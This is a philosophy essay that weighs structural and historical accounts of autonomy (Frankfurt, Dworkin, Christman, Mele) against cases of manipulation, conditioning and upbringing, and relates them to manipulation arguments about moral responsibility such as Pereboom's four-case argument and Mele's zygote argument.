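The main problem with Frankfurt's account is that the more thorough the manipulation is, the less he can object to its result. If the leader had changed only what Brian wanted and left him ashamed of wanting it, the desire would have been external to him. Because the leader also changed Brian's attitude to the desire, it counts as Brian's. Most of us would expect deeper interference to do more damage to a person's autonomy. Frankfurt can still condemn the leader and hold him fully responsible for what Brian does. But once Brian endorses the desire, Frankfurt can't say that Brian fails to govern himself, which seemed to be the main thing wrong.

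Taylor also objects to how Frankfurt defends his answer. When Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise, he explained why people tend to think the opposite. In most cases where a person could not have acted differently, she also did not identify with what she did, so it is easy to mistake her lack of alternatives for what excuses her. Taylor says Frankfurt offers no such explanation for the intuition about manipulation and simply denies it.

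A similar explanation may apply to Brian's case. Real victims of cults are often frightened, exhausted or badly misinformed, which can impair their competence. If readers unconsciously add such details to Brian's story, their verdict may not count against Frankfurt. The explanation is less convincing for Irene, whose reasoning is as good as ever but whose devotion still troubles many people. To address this problem, Dworkin added a condition of procedural independence, which requires that manipulation has not subverted the person's reflection.

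### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

Advertising is a more familiar influence on desire than cults or conditioned societies. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Robert Arrington defends advertisers with an argument like Frankfurt's. He grants that advertisements induce desires, but argues that consumers accept most of these desires and that these desires are therefore autonomous.

Suppose Owen buys an expensive running watch after months of advertisements that show its owners among admiring friends. He likes the watch and is glad he wanted it. Arrington's argument applies to him most easily on Frankfurt's later view, on which acceptance is the default. The argument is harder to make on Frankfurt's 1971 view, on which a desire becomes someone's own through a second-order volition. Few people form such volitions about products like watches or toothpaste, so most shoppers would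 count as acting wantonly.

Even the 1971 version explains one common complaint about advertising. If Owen had been trying to save money and had bought the watch against his resolution, he would have resembled the unwilling addict. The advertisers would then have helped get him to act on a desire he did not want to act on.

Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replies to Arrington that consumers also want not to be manipulated. This is a higher-order desire too, so Arrington cannot dismiss it as irrelevant. If Owen found out how the campaign worked, he might reject his desire for the watch because he does not want to be manipulated, and Frankfurt could then agree that the desire was external.

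But suppose Owen never finds out that he was manipulated. He wants the watch and wants not to be manipulated, and he feels no conflict between the two. The advertisers have frustrated the second desire, but it doesn't follow that the first is not his own. A pianist may wish that someone kinder had taught her to love the piano, yet the love is still hers. Crisp's reply shows that Owen has a complaint against the advertisers. To show that his desire for the watch is inauthentic, Crisp must also show that its origin can matter even when Owen doesn't know about it.

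One way to make that claim is to ask what the person would accept if she knew more. Taylor describes Samantha, who walks past a man slumped in a doorway on her way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. She would have stopped if nobody had told her she was late, and she would be shocked to learn that this had made the difference. Taylor argues that an action is not truly the agent's own if she would not have accepted the desire behind it had she known all of that desire's causes when she acted. He thinks Frankfurt's followers should welcome this condition, since it still relies on the agent's own attitudes. For advertising, the result would vary between consumers. Owen might be indignant about the campaign, while his neighbour, who bought the same watch, might be amused and go for a run anyway.

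### The verdict on Irene

Irene's devotion to relieving poverty easily meets Frankfurt's conditions for an ideal to be a person's own. She wants her concern for poor people to move her, is glad to be someone who has it, and has no interest in changing.

A critic might reply that her satisfaction is not properly reflective, because she cannot understand how things are with her if she knows nothing about the conditioning. Frankfurt could hardly accept this and still claim that origins are irrelevant.

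Frankfurt has to give the same verdict on every variant, because Irene ends up with the same structure of attitudes in all of them. The charity treats her much better in the persuasion variant, but on his account that does not make the ideal any more hers. His 2002 reply covers the illness variant almost word for word, since he treats natural forces and deliberate designs alike there. The cruel ideal is also her own, because second-order volitions do not need a moral basis. His account therefore does not support the view that the generous ideal belongs to Irene and the cruel one does not.

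Frankfurt's account gives a different result for the early weeks of the conditioning. Suppose a photograph of a hungry child gives the old Irene a rush of warmth, which she finds embarrassing and tries to shake off. At that stage the feeling is external to her. It becomes hers when she stops resisting and accepts it. On Frankfurt's later view, this is so even if she stopped resisting only because she was tired of the effort.

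Her reaction to learning the truth would matter in a similar way. If she turned against her devotion and tried to get rid of it, it would stop being hers from then on, but Frankfurt would not conclude that it had never been hers. If she shrugged and kept giving, it would remain hers, on his account, even if the charity had conditioned her to shrug.

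## Independence and personal history in Dworkin, Christman and Mele

Gerald Dworkin agreed with Frankfurt that autonomy has to do with a person's attitude to her own motives, but he also cared about how she came to have that attitude. His account in the 1970s combined authenticity with procedural independence. By authenticity he meant that a person reflects on her desires, goals and values and identifies with them. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, explained procedural independence as the absence of influences that make this identification "in some way alien to the individual". (Because he used "authenticity" for the identification alone, a motive could be authentic in his sense without being the person's own.)

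The added condition gives the verdict on Brian that Taylor wanted, since Brian identifies with his desire to enrich the cult's leader only because the leader manipulated him into doing so. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls views like Frankfurt's structural and views like Dworkin's procedural, and treats them as rival answers to the regress of higher-order desires. Frankfurt's answer appeals to the person's present attitudes, while Dworkin's appeals to how she came to have them.

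According to Christman's 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Irving Thalberg thought that this restarts the regress, because if the identification must itself be autonomous, it seems to need another identification above it. This argument seems too quick, because whether a hypnotist produced someone's attitude is a question about causes, and she does not need a third-order desire to settle it.

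### Which influences subvert reflection?

A more serious difficulty is circularity. Dworkin wrote that spelling out procedural independence means separating influences that subvert people's reflective faculties from those that promote and improve them. A law student reflects better if her tutor makes her argue for the side she dislikes, and presumably worse if he hypnotises her. But if we say that hypnosis subverts her reflection because it makes her conclusions less her own, we have used the idea that the condition was meant to explain.

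We could say instead that hypnosis makes her reason badly. That is not circular, but it counts as legitimate any influence that changes what she cares about without impairing her reasoning. Or we could say that an influence improves reflection when it leads people to better values. In that case the charity improved Irene's reflection, and the account loses the neutrality about content that Dworkin wanted.

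Nearly everyone agrees that hypnosis and threats subvert reflection and that evidence and argument do not. A list of these agreed cases would be enough for many practical purposes, such as deciding whether a patient's consent is valid. But it would not tell us whether advertising subverts reflection, or whether a charity does so when it conditions people to be kind.

Marilyn Friedman raised another problem, which Christman also reports. Suppose a woman was brought up to believe that a wife's place is in the home, and she makes herself do the washing up on principle even though she hates it. Frankfurt and Dworkin look to her principles for her real point of view, but her dislike of washing up may be a better guide to it. Procedural independence solves only part of this problem. It lets Dworkin say that the principles are not her own, but he can't count the dislike as her own either, because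 she doesn't identify with it.

In 1988 Dworkin dropped identification and redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this as the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire. Dworkin's earlier formula seemed to imply that a smoker who hated his craving could become more autonomous simply by learning to like it. The new definition avoids this implication, because if the smoker could always ask whether he identified with the craving, learning to like it adds nothing to his autonomy.

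The new version is less useful for judging a single ideal, because a capacity belongs to a person, not to one of her motives. This did not trouble Dworkin, who, as Vice (1999) points out in *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature*, was interested in the quality of whole lives and declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy because he thought they would rob the concept of its complexity. Still, someone could have the full capacity and hold one or two ideals that a manipulator gave her.

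Vice uses novels to argue that even the older formula, with both its conditions, is too easy to satisfy. Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, identifies with his profession and reflects at length on what makes a butler great. Vice denies that he governs his own life, because the social world he serves has shaped his character in a way that prevents it. She would require what she calls radical reflection and the competence to act on it. She thinks some values make these impossible because of their content, so her position is close to the substantive accounts.

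### Christman's test of resistance

John Christman moved the question from a person's attitude to a desire to her attitude to the process that produced it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
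2. Factors that inhibit self-reflection did not produce this lack of resistance, or would not have produced it.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Tomás wants to be a surgeon because his parents, both surgeons, praised every sign of interest in medicine and went quiet when he talked about anything else, though he never noticed. He fails the first condition if he would have resisted their influence had he noticed it, however much he now enjoys surgery. If he would have gone along with it, he meets the first condition. The second condition rules out the case in which he would have gone along only because he was too frightened of his father to think about it. The third rules out the case in which he would have told himself, against plain evidence, that his parents did not mind what he became. Minimal rationality requires little more than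 freedom from obvious inconsistency, so Tomás need not have had good reasons for going along.

This test is attractive partly because it takes account of history but still leaves the verdict to the agent, so no outsider has to decide whether the parents' method was a good one. It also eases the circularity worry somewhat, because whether fear would have stopped Tomás from thinking about his upbringing is largely a question for psychologists. The worry remains for influences that leave someone free to reflect but change what she cares about when she reflects.

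Mele objected that a desire can be autonomous when it forms and stop being so later. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience directly, and she succeeds. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and rationally judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously, but it is hard to believe that she is still autonomous in having it. Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History* that on Christman's original model, a desire that once passes the test remains autonomous for as long as it exists.

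In 1993 Mele therefore proposed a condition about the present. A person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Mele reported that Christman, in correspondence, wanted his own rationality requirement to cover the present as well as the past, which Mele called a promising step. This change probably wouldn't help with Alice, though, because her judgment about heroin is already rational but has no effect on her desire.

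In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) replied to Mele and slightly revised his account. He conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires and hoped that his model would also apply to values and character traits, as it must if it is to cover ideals. He also suggested that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, meaning a person's power to put her desires to good effect. On that view, perhaps Alice lacks freedom rather than autonomy, though it seems strange to call someone self-governing with respect to a craving she wants to get rid of but cannot.

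Christman admitted that other problems remained. Accidental and irrelevant factors could affect what someone would have done if she had paid attention. Tomás, for example, might have shrugged at sixteen only because he was in love that month. A person may also hate how she acquired a trait that she values, like the pianist who wished for a kinder teacher. The 1991 test measures the wrong thing in such a case, because it seems to make the love of the piano depend on how much the pupil would have put up with.

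### From resistance to alienation

Christman's later test handles the piano example better. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) describes the test, which comes from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. It applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments, which would include her ideals. She must be competent to form effective intentions based on the value and have a general capacity for critical reflection. The value is authentic if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, without distortion, and in light of an adequate description of how she acquired it.

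A person is alienated from a value when she feels and judges that she can't keep it as part of an acceptable story of her life. Christman describes this as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". The pianist may always resent her teacher without feeling this way about playing. The test of non-alienation is weaker than Frankfurt's wholehearted endorsement, since a person can disapprove of a trait without wanting to disown it, but it demands more than admitting that one has the trait.

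Quante doubts that this is an improvement. If mild discomfort with a value counts as alienation, the new test is about as demanding as wholehearted endorsement was. If only deep and violent rejection counts, almost everything passes, because Christman associates deep alienation with being unable to present even a minimally settled sense of oneself to other people. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and look for specific grounds to challenge that presumption. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, objects to tests of both endorsement and non-alienation, arguing that alienation can itself be authentic. For example, a comedian might never have made peace with his own anxiety, yet his friends might hardly recognise him without it.

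Weimer's criticism is the most damaging in cases of manipulated ideals. He notes that Christman's later view is no longer strictly historical, because it depends on how a person would now respond to the story of her past. Her present character determines that response, so a manipulator who changed her character may have determined the response too.

### Ann and Beth

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele imagines two gifted philosophers. Ann works very long hours because, after much thought, she values philosophy above everything else. Beth has thought just as carefully and values other things more. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers to find out what drives Ann. Without Beth's knowledge, they instil the same values in her and remove the values that competed with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it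 completely.

The two women now match in their values, their desires about those values and their satisfaction with them, which is all that matters to a structural account. If Ann governs herself in her devotion to philosophy and Beth does not, the explanation must lie outside their present psychology, most obviously in their pasts. Two banknotes can likewise be indistinguishable under a microscope when only one came from the mint. The comparison shows that there is nothing strange about a property that two perfect duplicates do not share. It does not prove that self-government depends on history, because a defender of Frankfurt can answer that self-government is more like physical fitness, which depends on one's condition now and not on how one got into it.

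Someone who wants to keep a structural account can deny that Ann and Beth differ in autonomy, as Frankfurt would, or look for a hidden difference between them in the present. Weimer attributes the second strategy to David Shoemaker, who suggests that implanted attitudes are not open to critical reflection and change. Weimer replies that they could be. The brainwashers could leave Beth's capacity to reflect intact and make the new values so central to her that she starts from them whenever she evaluates anything else. She might then question her friendships or how she spends her weekends, but never find an occasion to question the value she places on philosophy.

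### Bypassing and values that a person cannot shed

On Mele's own account, autonomy requires authenticity, and bypassing can rule authenticity out. A process bypasses a person's capacities for control over her mental life when it gives her an attitude without engaging them. These include the capacities to assess and revise her values and to identify with values on the basis of informed reflection. Ann used such capacities in forming her values, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

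On this view, a value acquired through bypassing is inauthentic only if the person is also practically unable to shed it. This means that her psychology keeps her from voluntarily creating the conditions in which she could give it up, and that those conditions will not arise in some other way. A catchy jingle may leave someone with a fondness for a brand of soap that she could drop next week if she wanted to. Because she has control over the fondness now, its origin matters less.

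A value can be authentic even if the person is unable to shed it. Mele describes a father so devoted to his children that he could not uproot his devotion if he tried, and Frankfurt uses the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly declared that he could do no other. If these men became so firm through their own reflection and choices, their firmness does not count against their autonomy. Mele calls a value "compelled" when it came about through bypassing and the person cannot practically shed it. He makes an exception if the person arranged the bypassing herself, for example by paying a hypnotist to cure her fear of spiders. He also makes an exception if she has, or has had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the new value, so long as those attitudes are not themselves products of the same sort of interference.

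Mele's condition is negative, in that it rules out a certain kind of past but does not require any particular one. He supports this with the example of Athena, a being who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and a robust ability to shed any of them. Mele does not claim that Athena is possible, but if she is, she could hold her values autonomously from the start, and a theory that required everyone to have shaped their own character would wrongly exclude her.

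Weimer thinks Mele's account wrongly counts Alice as autonomous. She chose her addiction after reflection, so nothing bypassed her capacities, and her desire for heroin is not compelled in Mele's sense even when she can no longer get rid of it. Weimer would restore and strengthen a condition about the person's present state. A person must be able to recognise when new evidence calls for a value to be reconsidered, reconsider it rationally, and act on the result. Suppose someone had shown Luther good evidence that a translator had forged the passages he relied on. If he could not take in this evidence, we might start to doubt that he governed his convictions.

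### Sally's bad day

In his 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*, Mele tests a similar idea about moral responsibility. Chuck has worked for years at making himself ruthless, and he kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth, and her character leaves no room for a desire to hurt anyone. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her Chuck's. She wakes up, to her great surprise, wanting to kill her neighbour George, and that afternoon she does. Mele calls the story "One Bad Day". According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, many people will judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not, though the two may have very similar motives and abilities to respond to reasons.

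In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) concludes from such cases that an agent does not act freely and is not responsible for an action if three things are true. First, for years his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Second, manipulation to which he did not consent, and for which he is not responsible, then suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracted him. Third, either his new values leave him unable to do otherwise, as Luther was unable to recant, or the manipulators implanted the only values that would help him do otherwise. Sally's case meets all three. Like the condition about authenticity, Mele's condition is negative, so Athena could be responsible for the first thing she ever did.

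In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of the book, Wenzel shares Mele's verdict on Sally and on the reverse story, in which manipulation makes Chuck kind for a day. Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could accept it too, by saying that Sally doesn't really identify with her desire because she is not herself. Frankfurt left some room for this in 2002, when he added, in a passage Mele quotes, that desires have to be "relatively well integrated" into a person's general psychic condition to be genuinely hers. Sally's new desire surprises her, and presumably fits poorly with her memories and habits.

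So some of the example's force may come from how suddenly Sally's values change rather than from their history. If she had lived with Chuck's values for twenty years and built her life around them, the reply from integration would no longer be available, and Frankfurt would hold her responsible. Many readers would probably hesitate to excuse her by then too. That is awkward for anyone who thinks a bad origin permanently spoils a value, but less so for Mele's condition about responsibility, which applies only to very recent manipulation.

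Mele also doubts that every implanted attitude removes responsibility. In his example, Phil believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and gives himself some credit. Mele expects most readers to find Phil responsible for helping. The surgery changed what Phil thinks of himself, but he would have helped without it.

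### Subtle indoctrination

Brainwashing by neurologists is very different from what happens to real people. Mirja Pérez de Calleja, in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019), argues that victims of a subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination meet the conditions of all the main accounts of autonomy, yet are not autonomous in endorsing the beliefs and values it gives them. She concludes that autonomous reasoning and reflective endorsement also require an emotional condition.

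The following case gives the argument some force. Ruth joins a religious community whose leaders welcome questions and answer them patiently. They also let her see, every week, how much it grieves everyone when a member drifts away. Before long, serious doubt makes her feel sick with guilt, so she examines each difficulty carefully but stops just before the guilt would start. Ruth endorses her faith, which satisfies Frankfurt's condition. She can ask whether she identifies with it, and nobody has hypnotised or threatened her, so Dworkin has no obvious objection. If she reflected on how the community had influenced her, she would feel grateful and would not resist. And the leaders gave her reasons and let her weigh them, so it is hard to say that they bypassed her capacities.

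Ruth lacks the emotional freedom to take a doubt seriously. If autonomy had an emotional condition, this would be a defect in her autonomy even though she reasons well. She could still run a business or bring up a family, whereas the cults Metz describes in *Unlearning Agency* undermine or destroy a victim's sense of self and her competence as an agent. Metz offers his account to explain how people can harm themselves while doing what they claim to want, as when some men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for castration in accordance with their beliefs.

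A defender of the older accounts might say that they already cover Ruth, because guilt that stops someone from finishing a thought looks like one of Christman's factors that inhibit self-reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the procedural conditions as rather stringent. But the condition it mentions concerns circumstances that effectively prevent all reflection, and Ruth reflects a great deal. If we extend the condition to cover her, we have in effect accepted the emotional requirement. That requirement would then need a limit, because most decent people also feel sick at certain thoughts, such as abandoning their children, and we do not usually think this makes them less autonomous.

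### How the accounts judge Irene

Irene identifies with her devotion to the poor, so on Dworkin's earlier formula the verdict depends on whether the conditioning subverted her reflective faculties. The conditioning changed the feelings from which her reasoning starts without making her a worse reasoner, and the formula leaves open whether that counts as subversion. On his 1988 view she is probably an autonomous person, since she can still ask whether she wants to live this way, but that does not settle whether this particular ideal is hers.

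Christman's 1991 conditions give a clearer answer. The old Irene loved her comforts, and if she had noticed a charity teaching her to feel uneasy about them, she would surely have resisted. The ideal is therefore not hers, even though she is now glad to have it. The same is true in the illness variant if she would have fought the disease. The cruel ideal is not hers either. In the persuasion variant, the ideal is her own because she attended to the process and went along with it.

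But suppose the old Irene would not have objected. She might sometimes have wished that she cared more about other people. She might have been too indifferent to mind what anyone did to her feelings. Or the first month of conditioning might have made her so docile that she would have put up with the rest. Christman can exclude the docile Irene if this sort of docility inhibits self-reflection. But he has to accept that in the other two cases her devotion is her own. That is hard to accept in the case of the indifferent Irene, because her earlier indifference seems a poor basis for self-government.

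The hypothetical question is also strange to ask about covert conditioning. If Irene had attended to what the charity was doing, the conditioning might have failed or become more like training. And even if she would not have objected, she never agreed to it. Christman describes parents who secretly buy their adolescent daughter's clothes and choose her car. They violate her right to govern herself even if she remains able to do so, and the charity could wrong Irene in the same way whether or not she would have objected.

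On Christman's later view, we would tell the present Irene how she acquired her ideal and see whether she could still live with it. She might be horrified and want to be rid of it, or she might think of all the people she has helped and feel thankful. Her reaction is not part of the original case, so the verdict is open. But if she is thankful, the conditioning may be the reason, since she now judges everything by her concern for the poor. Christman could say that the implanted feelings distort her reflection, but he would have to show that they distort it rather than improve it, and so would face the same problem as Dworkin.

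The later test can even favour the cruel ideal. If Irene has been conditioned to be generous, she cares about how people treat one another and may well feel revulsion at what the charity did to her. If she has been conditioned to admire domination, she might admire the conditioners. The cruel value would then be authentic and the generous one would not, though conditioning would have produced either one.

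The conditioning bypassed Irene's capacities, and she did not arrange it. On Mele's account, if she also can't practically shed her devotion, it is compelled and not authentic, unless one of his exceptions applies. She could presumably pay a psychologist to undo the conditioning, but this would not help if her devotion made it psychologically impossible for her to contact one. If she could bring herself to do so, Mele's condition gives no ground for calling the ideal inauthentic. The same reasoning applies to the illness variant, since a disease bypasses her capacities as thoroughly as conditioning by a charity does.

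Whether she would have objected matters much less to Mele. An indifferent Irene is no better off, because indifference gives her no basis for identifying with the new ideal. An Irene who had long wished to be less selfish is better off, since that wish would have supported her devotion and could make the exception for earlier attitudes apply. This seems the right way to separate the two women. It also suggests that the real point of Christman's question about resistance was to find out whether anything in the old Irene favoured the change.

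She may be responsible for her donations in any case. Mele's condition about responsibility concerns people who change suddenly and whose earlier values ruled out even a desire to act as they do now. The charity changed her over several months, and though she cared for little beyond her own comfort, she may still have occasionally wanted to give a little money.

The emotional condition draws attention to an effect of Irene's conditioning that the other accounts leave out, her unease about her own luxuries. Suppose a friend tells her that she has given enough and should take a holiday. If she can think this over and decide to keep giving, the unease does not harm her autonomy. But if the idea fills her with such dread that she changes the subject, she is in Ruth's position, even if she compares aid programmes sensibly.

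## Whether ordinary upbringing differs from manipulation

Nobody chooses her parents or the stories she hears at the age of four. By the time she can judge the values that came with them, she has to judge partly by those same values. This is awkward for Dworkin, Christman and Mele, who all think that an ideal's origin can prevent it from being a person's own. The most serious objection to their accounts goes as follows:

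1. An ideal that someone holds because of manipulation is not her own.
2. Nothing relevant separates manipulation from the upbringing and luck that shape everyone's ideals.
3. Therefore, nobody's ideals are her own.

If this were right, Irene would be no worse off than a neighbour who learned generosity from his mother, and there would be no authentic ideals to contrast with hers. Few people can believe that, so presumably one of the premises is false. Frankfurt rejects the first. Historical accounts need something like that premise, at least for manipulation as thorough as Beth's, so their defenders have to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary upbringing.

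### Plum and Ernie

The form of the objection comes from a debate about free will. Compatibilists think people can be morally responsible even in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Derk Pereboom has argued against them since 1995 with four cases about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every case, Plum is responsive to reasons and his higher-order desires support what he does, so he meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for moral responsibility.

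De Marco and Cyr quote a recent version of Case 1 in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation, which makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide to kill White, a decision he would not otherwise have made. In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically, and years later he kills White as a result. In Case 3, nobody touches his brain, but his community trains him to be just as egoistic. In Case 4, he becomes the same sort of man by growing up in an ordinary deterministic world, with nobody manipulating him.

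Many readers judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Pereboom argues that no relevant difference separates any case from the next. For example, he thinks it hardly matters whether the neuroscientists act minutes or decades in advance, or whether a community produces the same result through training. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases. Mickelson divides the argument into three steps: a counterexample to compatibilists' conditions for acting freely, a generalisation to every such set of conditions, and an explanation of why they all fail.

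The egoistic community in Case 3 matters most for the objection about ideals, because most people were raised in a milder version of it. If training by a community is no better than a button, it is hard to see how anyone's upbringing could be acceptable on a historical account.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006), the goddess Diana knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She never interferes with Ernie during his life. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for bringing about the event. But the same zygote would have led to the same life if it had come about in the usual way, so it seems that ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do either.

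Determinism may not be what makes these stories troubling. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours, and whom manipulators give a killer's values overnight. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or fall unconscious. She still doesn't seem responsible for the killing. Mickelson argues that the problem in Ernie's case is luck in his constitution, because he did not create himself in the way freedom requires, and that deterministic laws are not the reason for this failure. The objection about ideals therefore doesn't depend on determinism, because everyone's starting point is a matter of luck whether or not the world is deterministic.

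### From responsibility to authenticity

Pereboom's and Mele's arguments are about responsibility. To apply them to ideals, we need the further premise that a value is not authentically someone's if the way she acquired it prevents her from being responsible for acting on it.

This premise is doubtful. The button in Case 1 affects how Plum reasons on one occasion, which might excuse him for killing White even if selfishness had been among his own values for years. Conversely, De Marco (2022) points out in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that, on Mele's account, a person may be compelled to possess a value without being compelled to act on it, so she may be responsible for an action that comes from an inauthentic value.

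Mele's example of Carl shows that an urge's origin in manipulation may matter little to responsibility. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator's subliminal messages give him an urge to eat one, which he can resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It is implausible that his responsibility for eating a biscuit depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally.

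We could drop the extra premise and rely directly on our reactions to manipulation. John Martin Fischer suggests that when people excuse manipulated agents, they are noticing a lack of autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. If he is right, we can learn more from the cases about authenticity than about responsibility. But then the claim that there is no relevant difference also has to be about authenticity, and Pereboom defends it only for responsibility. Whether Plum got his values from someone pressing a button or from his childhood might not affect how much blame he deserves, but it might still affect whether the values are his own.

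### The hard-line reply

Michael McKenna calls a reply to these arguments "hard-line" if it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt gives this kind of reply to nearly all the standard cases. McKenna defends the hard line by reversing Pereboom's argument. An open-minded inquirer who starts with ordinary Plum in Case 4 has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, so she should suspend judgment. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should also suspend judgment about Plum in Case 1.

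McKenna supports this with real cases of radical change. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that what they care about changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet other people still hold them responsible. He adds that our intuitions developed along with our ordinary practices, so we should not expect them to be decisive about imagined cases in which neuroscientists manipulate people by pressing buttons.

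The reversed argument has a more secure premise when it concerns ideals, because we don't usually doubt that a woman who learned honesty from her grandmother has honesty as an ideal of her own. If nothing relevant separates her from Irene, Irene's devotion to the poor is her own too. But the same reasoning would make Brian's devotion to the cult leader his own, and people turned to historical accounts to avoid that conclusion. The comparison with converts is also weaker for ideals, because people who hold a new convert responsible for leaving his job may still wonder, for the first few months, whether his new values are really his.

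A milder version of the hard line allows some difference between manipulated people and others. In 2004, McKenna suggested that manipulated people are as responsible as anyone for what they do afterwards but are responsible for fewer things, because they are not responsible for the characters they act from. We might similarly say that Irene's devotion is her own but that, unlike someone who worked for years to become generous, she cannot take credit for having it. This seems right, but it doesn't distinguish her from people who absorbed generosity from their parents without effort.

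### The same change with nobody behind it

"Soft-line" replies accept that manipulation excuses the victim but claim that ordinary people differ from him in some relevant way. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, notes that soft-liners therefore need a condition on responsibility that compatibilists can accept and that the agent meets in some of the cases but not in others. The condition might be that no process bypassed his capacities to assess his values, or that his actions did not result from a manipulator's will.

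Stephen Kearns argues that manipulation cases can support an argument about responsibility only if manipulation differs from ordinary upbringing. Either the manipulation undermines responsibility, in which case ordinary people who escape it are in a better position, or it doesn't, and the examples don't need the neuroscientists. There should then be equally convincing examples of people in deterministic worlds who lack responsibility although nobody has manipulated them. Kearns doesn't find any. We can ask the same about ideals. If Irene's devotion seems alien only because of the conditioning, we can't draw conclusions from her case about her neighbour's childhood.

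Cases without a manipulator help decide between the two soft-line replies. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Mele's Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up, deliberates much as Sally did and kills her neighbour. If Natalie is not responsible, the reason cannot be that someone manipulated her. The illness variant of Irene's case has the same structure but a good result, and it is hard to see why her devotion would be any more her own if a disease rather than a manipulator had caused it.

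A defender of the manipulator-focused reply could say that the conditioned Irene has an additional problem because she is carrying out the charity's plan. That does give her a further complaint, but parents have plans for their children too. *Zygote Argument Remixed* compares Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Those intentions seem irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult. Similarly, if a farmer's daughter loves farming, that love is no less her own if her parents had her in the hope that she would take over the farm. So having a purpose for another person does not by itself make her ideals inauthentic, though it may lead someone to use methods that do.

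Bypassing explains Natalie's case but not Ernie's. Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass, and he later developed and used them like anyone else. De Marco and Cyr use his case to illustrate a general worry that, for any difference a soft-liner finds, an opponent can invent a case without it. But someone can take a soft line on Sally and a hard line on Ernie. This seems especially reasonable if the question is whether Ernie's ideals are his own. He did his own thinking, even though Diana knew in advance what he would conclude. He presumably had friends, read books and sometimes changed his mind.

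Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, proposes a different distinction, based on whether an agent's abilities are masked. A glass wrapped in packaging is still fragile, but the packaging masks its fragility by preventing it from breaking. Similarly, the neuroscientists in Case 1 leave Plum able to decide based on reasons but interfere with his use of that ability. Determinism doesn't mask anyone's abilities, just as it doesn't wrap every glass in packaging. This account is plausible for the button but less helpful with Irene, because nothing interferes with her reasoning once the conditioning is over.

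Xiaofei Liu argues that cases without a manipulator are a problem for bypassing too. In his version, a machine that nobody designed or controls sends out radio signals at random, and they shape Plum's character, values and patterns of reasoning as he grows up. Plum thinks like an ordinary person and kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world. If he is right, a bypassing theorist who excuses Plum has to excuse everyone, and one who holds him responsible has to hold manipulated people responsible too.

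De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. Suppose one burst suddenly reverses Plum's values, so that killing White attracts him for the first time and none of his old values remain to help him resist. A bypassing theorist can excuse this Plum without excusing people who have had no such reversal. But if a signal merely prompts him to think about his situation in a certain way, as a friend's provoking remark might, it is not very hard to accept that he is responsible, even if a manipulator sent the signal. A lifetime of such signals might affect him no more than marketing and product design affect everyone.

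The many cases in between vary in how many values the signal changes, how central those values are, and how much opportunity Plum has to evaluate the result. De Marco suggests that Plum's responsibility may diminish by degrees as the influence gets stronger. If authenticity also comes in degrees, we can reject the second premise of the objection by showing that most upbringing is nearer the weak end. But early upbringing seems to belong at the strong end, because people get nearly all their first values before they can evaluate any of them.

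### Children's first values

The concept of bypassing is hard to apply to small children. A two-year-old cannot assess whether sharing is worthwhile. If bypassing means failing to engage her rational capacities, all her first values come from it. If it means getting around capacities she already has, none of them do, and her parents could instil blind obedience without bypassing anything.

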